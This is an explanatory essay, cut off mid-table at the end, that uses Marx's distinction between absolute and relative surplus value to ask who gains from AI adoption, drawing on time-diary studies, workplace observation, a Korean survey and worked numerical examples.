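# Does Marx's distinction between absolute and relative surplus value predict who gains from AI?

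## Marx's two ways of increasing surplus value

Karl Marx distinguished two ways for an employer to get more unpaid work from an employee. Absolute surplus value comes from a longer working day. Relative surplus value comes from reducing the hours a worker needs to earn back the wage, while the length of the day stays the same. This happens when the goods that workers live on become cheaper to produce. Marx drafted the distinction in manuscripts of the early 1860s and set it out in the first volume of *Capital* (1867).

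Marx was writing about cotton mills and bakeries, and he wanted to know who gains when an hour of work produces more than it used to. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, mostly without his vocabulary. *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem* (2026), for example, distinguishes productivity growth whose gains go to the owners of capital from growth whose gains spread more widely. Marx begins his answer with what an employer buys from a worker.

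### Labour power, labour and the wage

On Marx's account, an employer who hires someone for the day buys the person's capacity to work, which Marx called labour power, rather than the day's work itself. The employer then puts that capacity to use. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx compared this to the difference between being able to digest and digesting, which takes "something more than a good stomach". Workers sell the capacity only for a limited time, since someone who sold it once and for all would be a slave.

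The distinction between labour power and labour matters because the value of labour power can be less than the labour an employer gets from it. In Marx's theory, the value of labour power is the labour time needed to produce what workers customarily consume. This covers food, fuel, clothing and housing, the upkeep of the children who will replace the worker, and the cost of training. It is more than bare survival because Marx included a "historical and moral element", so what counts as necessary depends on the country and on the comfort its workers have grown used to. If the average daily bundle takes six hours to produce, the value of a day's labour power is six hours, but the employer can still use it for ten or twelve.

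Marx divided the working day into two parts. In the first, which he called necessary labour, the worker produces the equivalent of the wage. The rest is surplus labour. Its product goes to the employer, and the value produced in it is surplus value, which in Marx's theory is the source of profit, interest and rent. For a wage worker, nothing marks where one part ends and the other begins. Marx contrasted the English mill hand with the peasant of Wallachia, in what is now Romania, who worked some days on his own field and others on the lord's estate and could see which was which. If a wage worker does six hours of each kind, we could equally say that thirty seconds of every minute go to the employer.

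Marx divided the money an employer lays out into constant capital, *c*, spent on machines and materials, and variable capital, *v*, spent on wages. He called the first constant because, in his theory, machines and materials add only their own value to the product. Wages buy labour power, which he thought was the one input that produces more value than it costs. He called the extra value surplus value, *s*. In chapter 9, his example is an employer who lays out £500, of which £410 is *c* and £90 is *v*, and ends up with goods worth £590, so *s* is £90.

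The rate of surplus value, *s/v*, is £90 over £90, or 100%, so the worker spends half the day earning the wage and half working for the employer. The rate of profit, *s/(c+v)*, is £90 over £500, or 18%. *Capital Vol. III Part I* treats them as two measurements of the same surplus and observes that the individual employer cares only about the rate of profit. The gap between the two rates widens as equipment accumulates. Marx's £410 of constant capital includes only £54 for machinery, the part that wore out, while the machinery in use was worth £1,054. Counting all of it, as the third volume does, raises the outlay to £1,500 and lowers the rate of profit to 6%, while the division of the working day stays the same.

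### A 12-hour day, worked two ways

In chapter 12 of the first volume, Marx uses an example to define the two terms. He assumes a 12-hour day with 10 hours of necessary labour and 2 of surplus labour. An hour of labour produces sixpence of value, so the day produces six shillings (a shilling is twelve pence). The worker receives five shillings as the wage and the employer keeps one. The employer wants three hours of surplus labour instead of two.

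| | Necessary labour | Surplus labour | Daily wage | Surplus value | *s/v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 12-hour day | 10 hours | 2 hours | 5s | 1s | 20% |
| Longer day, 13 hours | 10 hours | 3 hours | 5s | 1s 6d | 30% |
| Cheaper necessaries, 12-hour day | 9 hours | 3 hours | 4s 6d | 1s 6d | 33⅓% |

The last row is Marx's own, but the middle row is calculated from his figures and does not appear in the chapter. It follows the method of his chapter on the working day, where necessary labour stays at 6 hours and lengthening the day from 7 hours to 9 and then 12 raises the rate of surplus value from 16⅔% to 50% and then 100%.

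Both routes give the employer the same extra sixpence, but the rates of surplus value differ. The rate is *s/v* = (*T* − *N*)/*N* = *T/N* − 1, where *T* is the length of the day and *N* is necessary labour. Lengthening the day raises *T* and leaves the wage unchanged. Making the worker's means of subsistence cheaper lowers *N*, so the same three hours of surplus labour are set against a smaller wage bill.

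The two methods also differ in their effect on the total new value produced. A 13-hour day produces six shillings and sixpence, and the employer's gain comes from the additional hour. A 12-hour day still produces six shillings however productive the worker becomes, because in this theory labour time alone determines the amount of new value. The employer's gain therefore comes out of the wage. A worker whose wage falls from five shillings to 4s 6d can still buy the same goods, because their price has fallen by the same amount. In its simplest form, Marx's theory predicts that when productivity rises, the employer receives the whole benefit of the cheaper goods.

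Only some rises in productivity increase surplus value this way, though. The cheaper goods have to be things workers buy, or materials and equipment for making those things. A fall in the cost of luxuries does not change *N*. One manufacturer also cannot bring about the result alone, since a shirtmaker who finds a quicker method lowers the value of labour power only slightly, and does so for every employer. The shirtmaker's motive is extra surplus value, the temporary additional gain a firm makes when it produces below the usual cost in its trade.

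### What the example takes for granted

The 30% in the middle row assumes that the thirteenth hour is unpaid. If the employer paid for it at the old hourly rate of fivepence, wage and surplus would both rise and *s/v* would stay at 20%. Marx worked through such cases in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, starting from a 10-hour day with 6 hours of necessary labour and a rate of surplus value of 66⅔%. Two more unpaid hours raise the rate to 100%. If the worker receives the full value of one of the two hours, the rate rises to only about 71%. If the worker receives an hour and a half's worth, it falls to 60%, so longer hours alone are a poor guide to who gains.

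The model rests on three further assumptions, the first of which is that labour power sells at its value. Marx saw that an employer could also get nine hours of necessary labour and three of surplus labour by cutting the wage to 4s 6d while the cost of living stayed the same. He left this out of the analysis, though he admitted "the important part which this method plays in actual practice". This is a large omission for anyone applying the theory now, because an employer who uses the threat of automation to hold down pay is increasing surplus value in a way that is neither absolute nor relative.

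The second assumption is a customary basket. In chapter 17 Marx treats the quantity of necessaries that an average worker consumes, in a given society at a given time, as constant; only its value changes. Without this assumption, the result is weaker. Suppose the old basket now takes 9 hours to produce instead of 10, but workers manage to keep a wage worth 9½ hours. They can buy about 6% more than before, while the employer's surplus still grows from 2 hours to 2½ and *s/v* rises from 20% to 26%. If they keep the full 10 hours' worth, they can buy 11% more and *s/v* does not change. Marx listed both outcomes in the manuscripts. In both, workers can buy more but don't get a larger part of what they produce.

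The third assumption is that labour time governs prices. In a footnote to chapter 9, Marx admits that his examples simply set prices equal to values, and he promises a less simple treatment in the third volume. Most economists today reject the idea. If only labour creates surplus value, then trades that use a lot of labour and little machinery should earn higher profits, but they do not. Marx saw this difficulty, but his solution fails, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. The entry also reports a deeper objection from the economist John Roemer, that a theory giving corn instead of labour the unique power to create more value than it costs would be formally identical. The labour theory still has defenders, including Foley (2025) in *Defending the Labor Theory of Value*, though his interviewers begin by telling him that mainstream economists and commentators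 on Marx widely dismiss it.

Less depends on the labour theory of value than one might expect. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2017), in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation*, first published in 1979, argued that the charge of exploitation never needed it. He replaced Marx's account of where surplus value comes from with the truism that the capitalist receives some of the value of the product. One can ask how large that part is and whether it is growing, whatever explains it. Cohen was concerned with injustice, but the same step works just as well for the question of who gets what. Screpanti, in *Marx’s theory of value, the ‘new interpretation’*, reports that almost all Marxists now accept that the theory of exploitation can do without values measured in embodied labour.

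In the table, wages are 83% of the new value at the start, 77% after the working day gets longer and 75% after necessaries get cheaper. Statistical agencies publish a similar figure, the labour share, which is the percentage of output or income that goes to workers as compensation. It can be measured in money, without a theory of value, but it can't be used to distinguish the two routes, because both lower it.

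### Two forms, often at once

In chapter 16, Marx wrote that from one standpoint any distinction between the two forms "appears illusory", because each presupposes the other. Relative surplus value requires a working day that already runs past the hours of necessary labour, or there would be no surplus to enlarge. Absolute surplus value requires labour productive enough for workers to cover their keep in only part of a day. He argued that the difference reappears once an employer wants to raise the rate of surplus value. If productivity and the intensity of labour (how much work goes into an hour) stay the same, only a longer day will raise it. If the day cannot get longer, necessary labour has to take up a smaller share of it.

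Employers can use both methods at once. Marx claimed in the manuscripts that capital tends to develop surplus value "simultaneously in both forms". His evidence was the English factory, where hours grew as machines made labour more productive, until Parliament capped them. In an example from Chapter 12, a worker whose productivity rises tenfold makes 1,200 articles in 12 hours instead of 120, and the employer can still lengthen the day to 14 hours and get 1,400.

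The theory is hard to use for forecasting because it is consistent with longer hours, cheaper goods, or both. But if the model's assumptions hold, it rules out workers keeping the same share of the value they produce when the cost of their necessaries falls and the length of the working day stays the same.

### Who stands to gain from AI

An AI model is a trained program that produces text, code, images or decisions, and a handful of firms build the leading ones. Suppose an insurance company pays for a model to draft its claims letters. In this report, the developer is the company that built and owns the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The insurer is an adopting firm, one that pays to use AI in its own production. Policyholders are the customers, who may or may not see lower premiums. The workers include claims handlers who now work with the model, former handlers it replaced,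 and the developer's own staff.

Marx's scheme has an employer and a worker. He describes the length of the working day as the result of a struggle between "collective capital" and "collective labour", in which both sides have equal rights and force decides. Applied to the insurer, this scheme leaves out most of the people in the example. The remaining claims handlers have a wage and a rate of surplus value. The fee for the model is part of constant capital, *c*, as is the cost of furniture. Former handlers earn no wage from the insurer, so its *s/v* doesn't include them, though Marx wrote about displaced workers elsewhere in the same book. Customers affect the ratio only to the extent that they are also workers whose necessities have become cheaper. The developer is another employer with its own *v* and *s*, and neither firm's rate of surplus value determines what the insurer will pay the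 developer for the model.

In chapter 9, Marx used figures for an acre of wheat in 1815, adding together £1 8s of rent, £1 2s of the farmer's profit and interest, and £1 1s of tithes, rates and taxes. He counted all of this as surplus value, which different people share "under different pretexts". He wanted to find the size of the surplus before considering how it was divided, and in the third volume he still set aside its division into interest, ground rent and taxes when he took up the rate of profit. He also argued there that selling a good above or below its value changes only how the surplus is divided, not its size.

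Much of the debate about AI is over how the gains are divided. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) expects productivity gains to be distributed unevenly, depending on ownership, competition in product markets and workers' bargaining power. Bargaining power concerns the employer and the worker, but ownership and competition also involve the developer, its rivals and the customer, and Marx's two-party scheme has no terms for how gains pass between them.

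## Longer hours and harder work with AI

A longer working day is the easier of Marx's two routes to surplus value to check, because people can count hours. It also seems the less likely one for AI, since a tool that drafts a claims letter in a minute should let the claims handler go home early. But people expected the same of steam-powered machinery, and Marx thought that factory owners who bought machines to save labour then kept their workers at them for longer.

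### Why a labour-saving machine lengthens the day

In chapter 15 of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx gives several reasons why machinery leads employers to lengthen the working day. One is the cost of leaving equipment idle. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for 7½ years passes on as much value to its products as one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years, but its owner recovers the outlay, and collects the same surplus value, in half the time. A longer day also raises output with no new spending on machinery or buildings, although it uses more materials. Marx quotes a cotton manufacturer, Ashworth, who told the economist Nassau Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless.

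A machine can also lose value without wearing out, when someone builds the same machine more cheaply or builds a better one. Marx called this moral depreciation. An owner who fears it wants to recover the machine's cost quickly, and the fear is greatest when a type of machine is new and improving rapidly.

Early adopters have a further motive to lengthen the working day. While rivals still use the old method, the market price reflects their higher costs, so the early firm earns extra surplus value on everything its workers make. Each additional hour is unusually profitable, and the owner tries to get as many as possible before the others catch up.

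Marx's last reason depends on his claim that only labour creates surplus value. Machines raise the surplus that each worker yields but reduce the number of workers. He compares 24 workers, who each give one hour of surplus labour in a 12-hour day, with the 2 workers who might replace them. The 24 give 24 hours of surplus labour in total. The 2 work only 24 hours between them, so they could not match that unless they lived on nothing. Marx thought that owners make up for the missing workers by lengthening the day of those who remain, without knowing that this is why they do it. An economist who rejects the labour theory of value will reject this argument too, but can still accept that idle equipment is expensive and that early adopters want to make the most of their lead.

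How far this applies to an insurer that pays for a model to draft its letters depends partly on how the model is priced. If the insurer pays a flat monthly fee for each claims handler, an extra hour of work spreads the fee over more letters, as an extra hour in the mill spread the cost of the looms. If the developer charges by the amount of text the model processes, the fee grows with every hour of use, like the cost of Marx's raw materials. Even a flat fee is small beside a salary, which makes it closer to Ashworth's spade than to his mill. The firms that own the data centres bear the large fixed cost, and their machines run around the clock whether or not anyone stays late. So an adopting firm's stronger motive for longer hours is probably its lead over its rivals. If the insurer's handlers now settle twice as many claims in an hour and premiums have not yet fallen, each of their hours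 is worth more to the insurer than before.

### From longer hours to denser ones

After the law limited the working day, some English mill owners stole time in small amounts. In chapter 10, Marx quotes factory inspectors who added up the minutes an owner could gain by starting early, stopping late, and cutting breakfast and dinner short. The total was 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or 27 working days a year.

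Marx describes how other owners obeyed the limit but got more work out of each hour, by running the machines faster and giving each worker more of them to tend. Lord Ashley told the House of Commons in 1844 that a worker following a pair of spinning machines had walked 8 miles in a 12-hour day in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832. In 1863 the MP Ferrand reported that one person with two helpers used to mind two looms, and that one person now minded three alone. Marx concluded that an hour of this more intense work contains more labour than an ordinary hour. On his figures, a 10-hour day of it produces as much value as a 12-hour day did before.

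Manufacturers had insisted that this was impossible because their workers already worked as hard as they could. Robert Gardner tested the claim in 1844 by cutting the day from 12 hours to 11 in his two factories at Preston. In the weaving department, where nothing else changed, average weekly earnings rose slightly, from 10s 1½d to 10s 3½d, because the weavers produced more in 11 hours than they previously had in 12. Gardner saved an hour's coal and gas, and the weavers gained an hour of free time. Leonard Horner, the factory inspector, still believed in 1845 that shorter hours would reduce output. Ten years later he cited that opinion as proof of how badly he had underestimated what machines and people could do. Marx's general picture is much darker than Gardner's example. He cites inspectors who thought that the faster machinery was damaging workers' health and perhaps killing some of them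 through lung disease.

Overwork can also reduce workers' lifetime pay by damaging their health. In *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx assumes that overwork shortens a working life from 20 years to 15. A weekly wage of 10 shillings would then have to rise to 13s 4d to keep lifetime pay the same. If it stays at 10 shillings, the employer has in effect cut the wage by a quarter. In chapter 17, Marx adds that even a rising wage can leave workers short if it does not cover the additional wear and tear, and that beyond a certain point no wage can cover it.

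### Is harder work absolute or relative surplus value?

Marxists disagree about whether harder work produces absolute or relative surplus value, and a variation on the earlier 12-hour example shows why. In that example, the worker needs 10 hours to earn back a wage of five shillings. Now suppose the worker does 13 hours' worth of work in the same 12 hours. The day produces six shillings and sixpence, the wage stays at five shillings, and the rate of surplus value rises from 20% to 30%. A 13-hour day at the old pace would give the same figures, which makes harder work look like a source of absolute surplus value. But the worker now earns back the wage in about 9 hours and 14 minutes, so necessary labour has shrunk within a day of unchanged length, which is how Marx defined relative surplus value.

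Marx himself discussed intensity in the part of *Capital* on relative surplus value. Mavroudeas and Ioannides (2011), in *Duration, Intensity and Productivity of Labour*, argue that he was right to do so, because longer and denser work are opposing trends. Employers who push one of them far enough have to give up some of the other. Basu, Haas and Moraitis (2024), in *Intensification of Labor and the Rate and Form of Exploitation*, come to the opposite conclusion using a mathematical model. In the version with a single good, corn, an hour of harder work yields *μ₁* times as much corn and creates *μ₂* times as much value. The value of a bushel then changes by the ratio *μ₂/μ₁*. If the hourly wage buys the same amount of corn as before, the rate of surplus value moves from *e* to *e′* according to

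(1 + *e′*)/(1 + *e*) = *μ₁*

so 20% more corn turns a rate of 100% into 140%. If *μ₁* and *μ₂* are equal, the worker's corn is worth what it was, and on their definition the whole gain is absolute. Part of it becomes relative only if output grows by more than value does, so that corn gets cheaper. Basu and colleagues conclude that the gain is absolute "in all realistic situations".

Deytha Mon and Hdez. Solorza (2023) respond to an earlier version of this model in *A Critique of the Simultaneist Interpretation of Work Intensity*. They argue that Marx allowed only for the case where the two factors are equal, because under harder work each article still takes as much labour as before. They think the other cases confuse harder work with better methods, and that it makes no sense to call a gain absolute when nobody has lengthened the day. Both sides agree that harder work raises the rate of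 surplus value, so most of the disagreement is over definitions.

*Intensities of Labour*, a mailing-list post by Lebowitz (2006), suggests that absolute surplus value comes from making workers exert themselves more, and relative surplus value from a better method that yields more without greater exertion. This is a better dividing line for the question of who gains. Two claims handlers might both settle 30% more claims with AI, one by working through lunch and the other because the software is good. Their employer's figures would look identical, but only the first handler has given something up. On this view longer hours and harder work belong together, and *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026), a guide to Marxist theories of work for people who design computer systems, also groups them this way.

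### What the route predicts for AI

If the insurer's claims handlers stay later or take fewer pauses for the same salary, they lose time or rest, and the insurer keeps the additional product. Its customers gain nothing, because in Marx's theory longer or harder work produces more articles without changing the value of each. The developer gains only through the insurer's payments for the model, which may rise if the price depends on use.

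The prediction assumes that pay stays the same. It fails if wages rise along with hours, if competition passes the gain on to customers, or if workers do the same job in less time and keep the time they save.

### Longer hours in American time diaries

The American Time Use Survey asks one person per household to account for the previous day in steps of 15 minutes. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the diaries of 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023, excluding the technology sector, and multiplies each day's figures by seven to estimate weekly totals. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by having a language model compare its tasks with the most-cited AI patents of the previous five years, and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. They ran a separate test around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using an existing ranking of exposure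 to generative AI.

The estimates below compare occupations a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking.

| Comparison | Extra work per week |
|---|---|
| 2023 against 2022, exposure to generative AI | 3.75 hours |
| 2004–2023, between occupations | 2.25 hours |
| The same, allowing for exposure to robots, routine work and offshoring | 1.8 hours |
| 2004–2023, within the same occupation as its exposure changed | 1.15 hours |

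The average week in the sample was 35.2 hours, counting days off. Most of the additional work time came out of leisure, mainly leisure away from screens. Jiang and colleagues found no sign that workers were covering for laid-off coworkers, since exposure had little relation to employment in these years.

The ChatGPT figure is the weakest of the four. It rests on about 8,000 diaries, and its standard error allows for anything from about 1 hour to 6½. An effect of nearly four hours is also hard to believe when, according to the McKinsey figures that Jiang and colleagues cite, only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI that year. The figures for the whole period are steadier but measure something broader. The AI patents that the paper singles out as high-impact include Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell communication system, so "AI exposure" before 2022 may mean something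 like exposure to good software. The within-occupation estimate of 1.15 hours is the most cautious, because it does not depend on comparing different occupations, such as managers and barbers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on the recorded hours of Danish workers, although these records could miss work finished at home in the evening.

The pay data complicate the simple prediction, because people worked longer but also earned more per hour. Hourly wages rose by 0.34% for each percentile in a ranking of occupations by how much AI complements their tasks instead of replacing them, or about 17% from the 25th percentile to the 75th. Much of this is probably because well-paid occupations rank high. Within the same occupation, hourly wages rose by 0.046% per percentile, or 2.3% over the same range, while weekly hours rose by 1.3, or nearly 4%.

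In chapter 17, Marx allows that when the working day becomes longer or more intense, it produces more value, and workers and employers can both take some of the increase. In his example, a day's value rises from six shillings to eight, and the wage and surplus value each rise from three shillings to four. The worker earns more, but *s/v* does not change. To know whether employers gained more than workers in the American data, we would need to know how much the additional hours produced. Jiang and colleagues have only indirect evidence on this. Among listed companies, each additional weekly hour that their model predicted for the workforce was associated with a return on assets about a quarter of a percentage point higher. Employers apparently shared in the gain, but we don't know how large their share was.

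The wage figures may also overstate hourly pay. For salaried workers, Jiang and colleagues calculated an hourly wage by dividing weekly earnings by the hours people say they usually work. If an employee starts answering messages at nine in the evening but doesn't count that time as part of the usual week, the diary will show longer hours while the calculated hourly wage stays the same, even though the actual hourly wage has fallen. The longer hours also appeared among workers paid by the hour, so unpaid overtime cannot fully explain them.

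Jiang and colleagues explain the longer day without any reference to Marx. They use a standard economic model in which an employer who cannot observe effort directly pays the worker a fixed sum plus a share of output. The worker then chooses an effort level of

*a* = *γ* / [*k*(1 + *krσ*²)]

where *γ* is how much an hour of effort produces, *k* is how unpleasant effort is, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and *σ* is the amount of noise in the employer's picture of how hard the worker is trying. AI that makes people more productive raises *γ*, and AI that improves monitoring lowers *σ*. Both lead to more work. In this account people work longer because it pays them to, whereas in Marx's they do so because the employer is in a position to insist. The rise in wages fits the economists' model better than his.

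### Harder work inside one company

Diaries cannot show how much work someone fits into an hour. A much smaller study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer to showing this. Ye spent eight months observing a 200-person US technology company whose employees had broad access to generative AI, and carried out more than 40 interviews.

Ye described the results in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school. Employees took on tasks that other people used to do, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which removed some of the natural pauses in their day. They also worked on several things at once, and some ran more than one AI agent while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Often nobody had asked them to do this. They talked about momentum while they worked,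 but looking back, some felt busier and less able to switch off.

The work closely resembles that of the mills. Running several agents at once is like minding three looms, and prompts sent at lunch fill the same minutes that Marx's inspectors counted. The important difference is that the software company's employees gave up those minutes voluntarily, whereas the mill owner took them. Ye worries that managers will start to expect the extra work that employees began out of enthusiasm. The employer would then get denser work for the same salary, as Marx predicted, without anyone having planned it.

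The study cannot establish how common the pattern is. It covers a single company, in the sector that Jiang and colleagues left out, and has no comparison group without AI. Ye also did not quantify the additional hours or discuss pay.

### When workers keep the time

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) report on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, conducted for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. For each of a worker's main tasks, Suh and Oh asked how AI had changed the time it took and how much the worker now produced, with output before AI set at 100.

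The recent users had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across the whole workforce, including people who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%. About half the users had saved almost nothing, while a few reported savings of over 20%.

Users who saved more time did not produce noticeably more, as they would have if they had used that time to do more of the same work. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. After allowing for age, education, occupation and other differences, the best estimate was that each additional 1% of time saved went with no additional output, give or take about a third of a percent. If users had put all the saved time into more of the same work, the increase would have been roughly 1%. Instead, the share of time at work that they spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Users who saved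 more time also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction, even at the same level of output.

In Marx's terms, these workers reduced the intensity of their labour. Their employers got the same product for the same wage, and any employer paying for the software was slightly worse off. The gain went to the workers and to the developer, which still collected its fee, while the employers got none of it, which is close to the reverse of the prediction.

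The survey relies on people's own estimates, and few people can tell a 5% difference in their output. Such errors push a correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40% of those attributed this to not being used to the tools yet. The additional leisure also does not account for all of the time saved. Still, people have little reason to exaggerate how much they slack off, and a strong link between saving time and producing more would probably have appeared despite the errors.

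### What decides who keeps the saved time

The American and Korean results conflict less than they seem to, because Suh and Oh asked people what AI had done to particular tasks, while Jiang and colleagues measured total working hours in exposed occupations. Someone can draft a report in half the time and still work longer if the employer now wants three reports. The remaining question is why some employers can claim the saved time and others can't.

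Employers can claim workers' spare time only if they know about it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the move to remote work in 2020, when many firms began to use software to monitor employees at home. They ranked 65 occupations that could be done remotely by how much AI could help an employer monitor the work. After 2020, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week. The self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such difference. Only about a tenth of the people in the survey are self-employed, so the study could have missed a small effect. But this is still the paper's most persuasive result, because if these jobs had simply become busier, the self-employed should have worked longer hours too.

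How workers are paid also affects how hard they work. Gardner's weavers produced as much in 11 hours as in 12 partly because their earnings depended on output. Qin and Cheon describe a later example from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who studied a machine shop where workers made a game of beating their piece-rate quotas. They worked hard because they enjoyed winning, and the employer collected the surplus without having to push them. Ye's account of excited employees working on six things at once sounds similar. Suh and Oh think that many Korean workers, by contrast, have fixed quotas. A worker who earns nothing extra for a second report has good reason to rest after finishing the first.

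In a cotton mill, the engine set the pace of work. A chatbot waits until someone types, so a worker who wants a break can take one. Agents are closer to the mill engine because they finish tasks at their own speed, and someone running several will usually find that one has stopped and needs an answer. The time diaries end in 2023, before agents became common at work, so they may understate AI's effect on the intensity of work.

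Bargaining power explains much of the remaining variation. Where vacancies were most plentiful relative to jobs, the rise in hours associated with AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller, which was enough to cancel it. Where many employers competed for the same kind of worker, the rise was three-quarters of an hour smaller. Marx would have expected this, since he thought that force decides how long people work. He would have been less likely to expect another finding by Jiang and colleagues, that hours also rose more in industries where firms had little power over prices. They infer that competition in those industries passes the productivity gain to customers and leaves firms with little to share, although they did not measure prices. If they are right, customers can benefit while workers put in longer hours, which Marx's first route on its own does not allow.

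None of these conditions is permanent. An employer who discovers that a report now takes half a day can ask for two a day, and Suh and Oh expect more output once firms change their incentives. Marx thought that when harder work spreads to every trade, it becomes the normal standard and no longer counts as additional. The leisure that Korean workers gained in 2025 is probably safest in jobs where managers cannot reliably measure what a person does in a day.

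### The people who make the models

Marx's first route applies directly to developers' own workers. These include engineers, researchers and the data annotators who label examples and grade a model's answers so that it can learn from them. If they work longer or faster for the same pay, the developer takes the gain as their employer and needs no fee from an adopting firm. Developers also have most of the motives that Marx gave to mill owners, since they depend on expensive chips that lose value whenever better ones appear, and a lead over their rivals may not last long. Several developers may want to hire the same researcher, who can therefore ask for a share of the gain or refuse the extra hours, as the American results on vacancies would suggest. But an annotator who works by the task is much closer to Gardner's weavers, except that a firm can often send the next batch of work to someone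 else, even in another country. The American diary figures cover neither researchers nor annotators well, because Jiang and colleagues left out the technology sector and the survey reaches only people who live in the United States.

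## Cheaper goods and the value of labour power

Through relative surplus value, Marx's second route, an employer can gain without anyone working longer or harder. If an insurer's claims handlers settle twice as many claims with AI, the insurer may profit, but the value of labour power falls only if insurance, or something else workers buy, gets cheaper.

### How cheaper boots lengthen the unpaid part of the day

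Marx explains the route with the example of a shoemaker who makes one pair of boots in a 12-hour day. Making two pairs in the same time takes new tools or a new method, so employers cannot use this route without changing how people work. Once the new method spreads through the trade, boots cost less, and if wages fall to match, every employer gains.

A faster tannery has the same effect, since boots contain the labour that went into the leather. This indirect effect matters for AI because much of what it produces is software, paperwork and design, which households seldom buy directly but which go into almost everything they do buy. AI that only makes yachts cheaper to design leaves necessary labour unchanged, because workers don't buy yachts.

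Each cheaper good counts only for its weight in the basket. If a good accounts for a fraction *w* of the labour in the basket, and AI removes a fraction *q* of the labour in that good, necessary labour falls from *N* to

*N* × (1 − *wq*)

A worker who earns back the wage in 4 hours of an 8-hour day does 4 hours of surplus labour. If AI halves the labour needed to produce a fifth of the basket (*w* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5), necessary labour falls to 3.6 hours and surplus labour rises to 4.4, so the rate of surplus value rises from 100% to 122%. Necessary labour would fall to 2 hours only if AI halved the labour needed for the whole basket.

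A single use of AI will usually reduce necessary labour by much less than that. Suppose insurance makes up 5% of the basket, claims handling accounts for a tenth of the labour behind a policy, and AI halves the labour of claims handling. Necessary labour then falls by 0.25%, or 36 seconds out of 4 hours. The total fall is the sum of many such savings in different trades.

If wages do fall with the cost of the basket, employers gain in proportion to what they pay in wages. If the basket gets 10% cheaper and wages drop by 10%, a care home that spends 70% of its budget on wages saves 7% of its costs, while a developer that spends 10% on wages saves 1%. The main winners from cheaper goods would therefore be firms with large payrolls, whether or not they used AI themselves. People who live on a fixed pension would gain too, because their income would stay the same as prices fell.

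### When wages buy more than before

The step from cheaper goods to lower wages is the doubtful one. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels defended it in *The Housing Question*, replying to Emil Sax, an Austrian economist who wanted workers to own their homes. Engels argued that if every worker in a district lived rent-free, wages there would eventually fall by the amount of the rent. Workers would still be paying for their houses, but "in unpaid labor to the factory owner". He argued likewise that if co-operative shops cut the price of food by 20%, and workers spent three-quarters of their wages on food, wages would end up 15% lower. This is the calculation above, with *w* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.2.

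Marx was less strict in chapter 17, where he allowed workers to keep part of the gain. Call the things that workers buy wage goods. Suppose productivity in the trades that make them rises by a rate *g*, while real wages, meaning the quantity of goods that a wage buys, rise by a rate *r*. Each item now takes 1/(1 + *g*) as much labour as before, and the worker gets (1 + *r*) times as many items. The labour time that the wage represents therefore changes by the factor

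(1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*)

This is less than 1 whenever real wages grow more slowly than productivity. Workers can then become better off while their share of what they produce shrinks.

In one of Marx's examples, a day's work produces six shillings of value and the worker gets half. Productivity then doubles. Marx mentions four possible wages, and the other columns are calculated from these.

| Daily wage after the doubling | What the wage buys, compared with before | Surplus value | *s/v* |
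|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 100% more | 3s | 100% |
| 2s 10d | 89% more | 3s 2d | 112% |
| 2s 6d | 67% more | 3s 6d | 140% |
| 1s 6d | the same | 4s 6d | 300% |

In the third row, workers can buy two-thirds more than before, but their share of the day's value has fallen from a half to five-twelfths. Marx thought that in such a case "the abyss between the labourer's position and that of the capitalist" would keep widening. Which row applies depends, he wrote, on the pressure of capital and the resistance of workers.

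Marx would say that the first three wages are above the value of labour power, because he measures that value by the old basket, which now costs 1s 6d. But if workers get used to the bigger basket, the value of labour power rises to match it, because Marx included a "historical and moral element" in that value. AI could become a necessity in the same way. A $20-a-month subscription would take up about 0.3% of an average American household's spending, and workers who could not do without it would need a slightly higher wage.

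The formula is true by definition. If wages buy 5% more and an hour of work produces 10% more, workers get a smaller share of the product, whether or not Marx's theory is right. The formula gives a prediction only if we add a rule for *r*. Marx's simplest model fixes the basket of goods that wages buy, which sets *r* at zero. Engels applies the same rule in his example of rent-free workers.

In chapter 24 Marx gives a looser rule. Real wages may rise, but they "never rise proportionally to the productive power of labour". If so, *r* is always less than *g*, which is enough to predict a falling share. But he does not argue for "never" there, and it contradicts the first row of the table, which he had described as possible seven chapters earlier. Cheaper goods alone do not determine whether *r* stays below *g*, which also depends on the relative bargaining power of workers and employers.

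### Why each doubling adds less

Even with *r* at zero, this route gives employers smaller gains each time productivity doubles. Marx explained why in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. His example is a worker who earns a day's keep in half a day. When productivity doubles, a quarter of a day is enough, and surplus labour grows from half of the day to three-quarters. After a second doubling it is seven-eighths. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, surplus labour grows by *N* − *N/m*, so it can never grow by more than the necessary labour that remains.

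The table applies this to an 8-hour day, assuming that productivity rises equally in every trade and workers keep consuming the same basket of goods. The last column shows the quantity of goods that goes to the employer, measured in units of what an hour of work originally produced.

| Productivity | Necessary labour | Surplus labour | *s/v* | Goods for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 100% | 4 |
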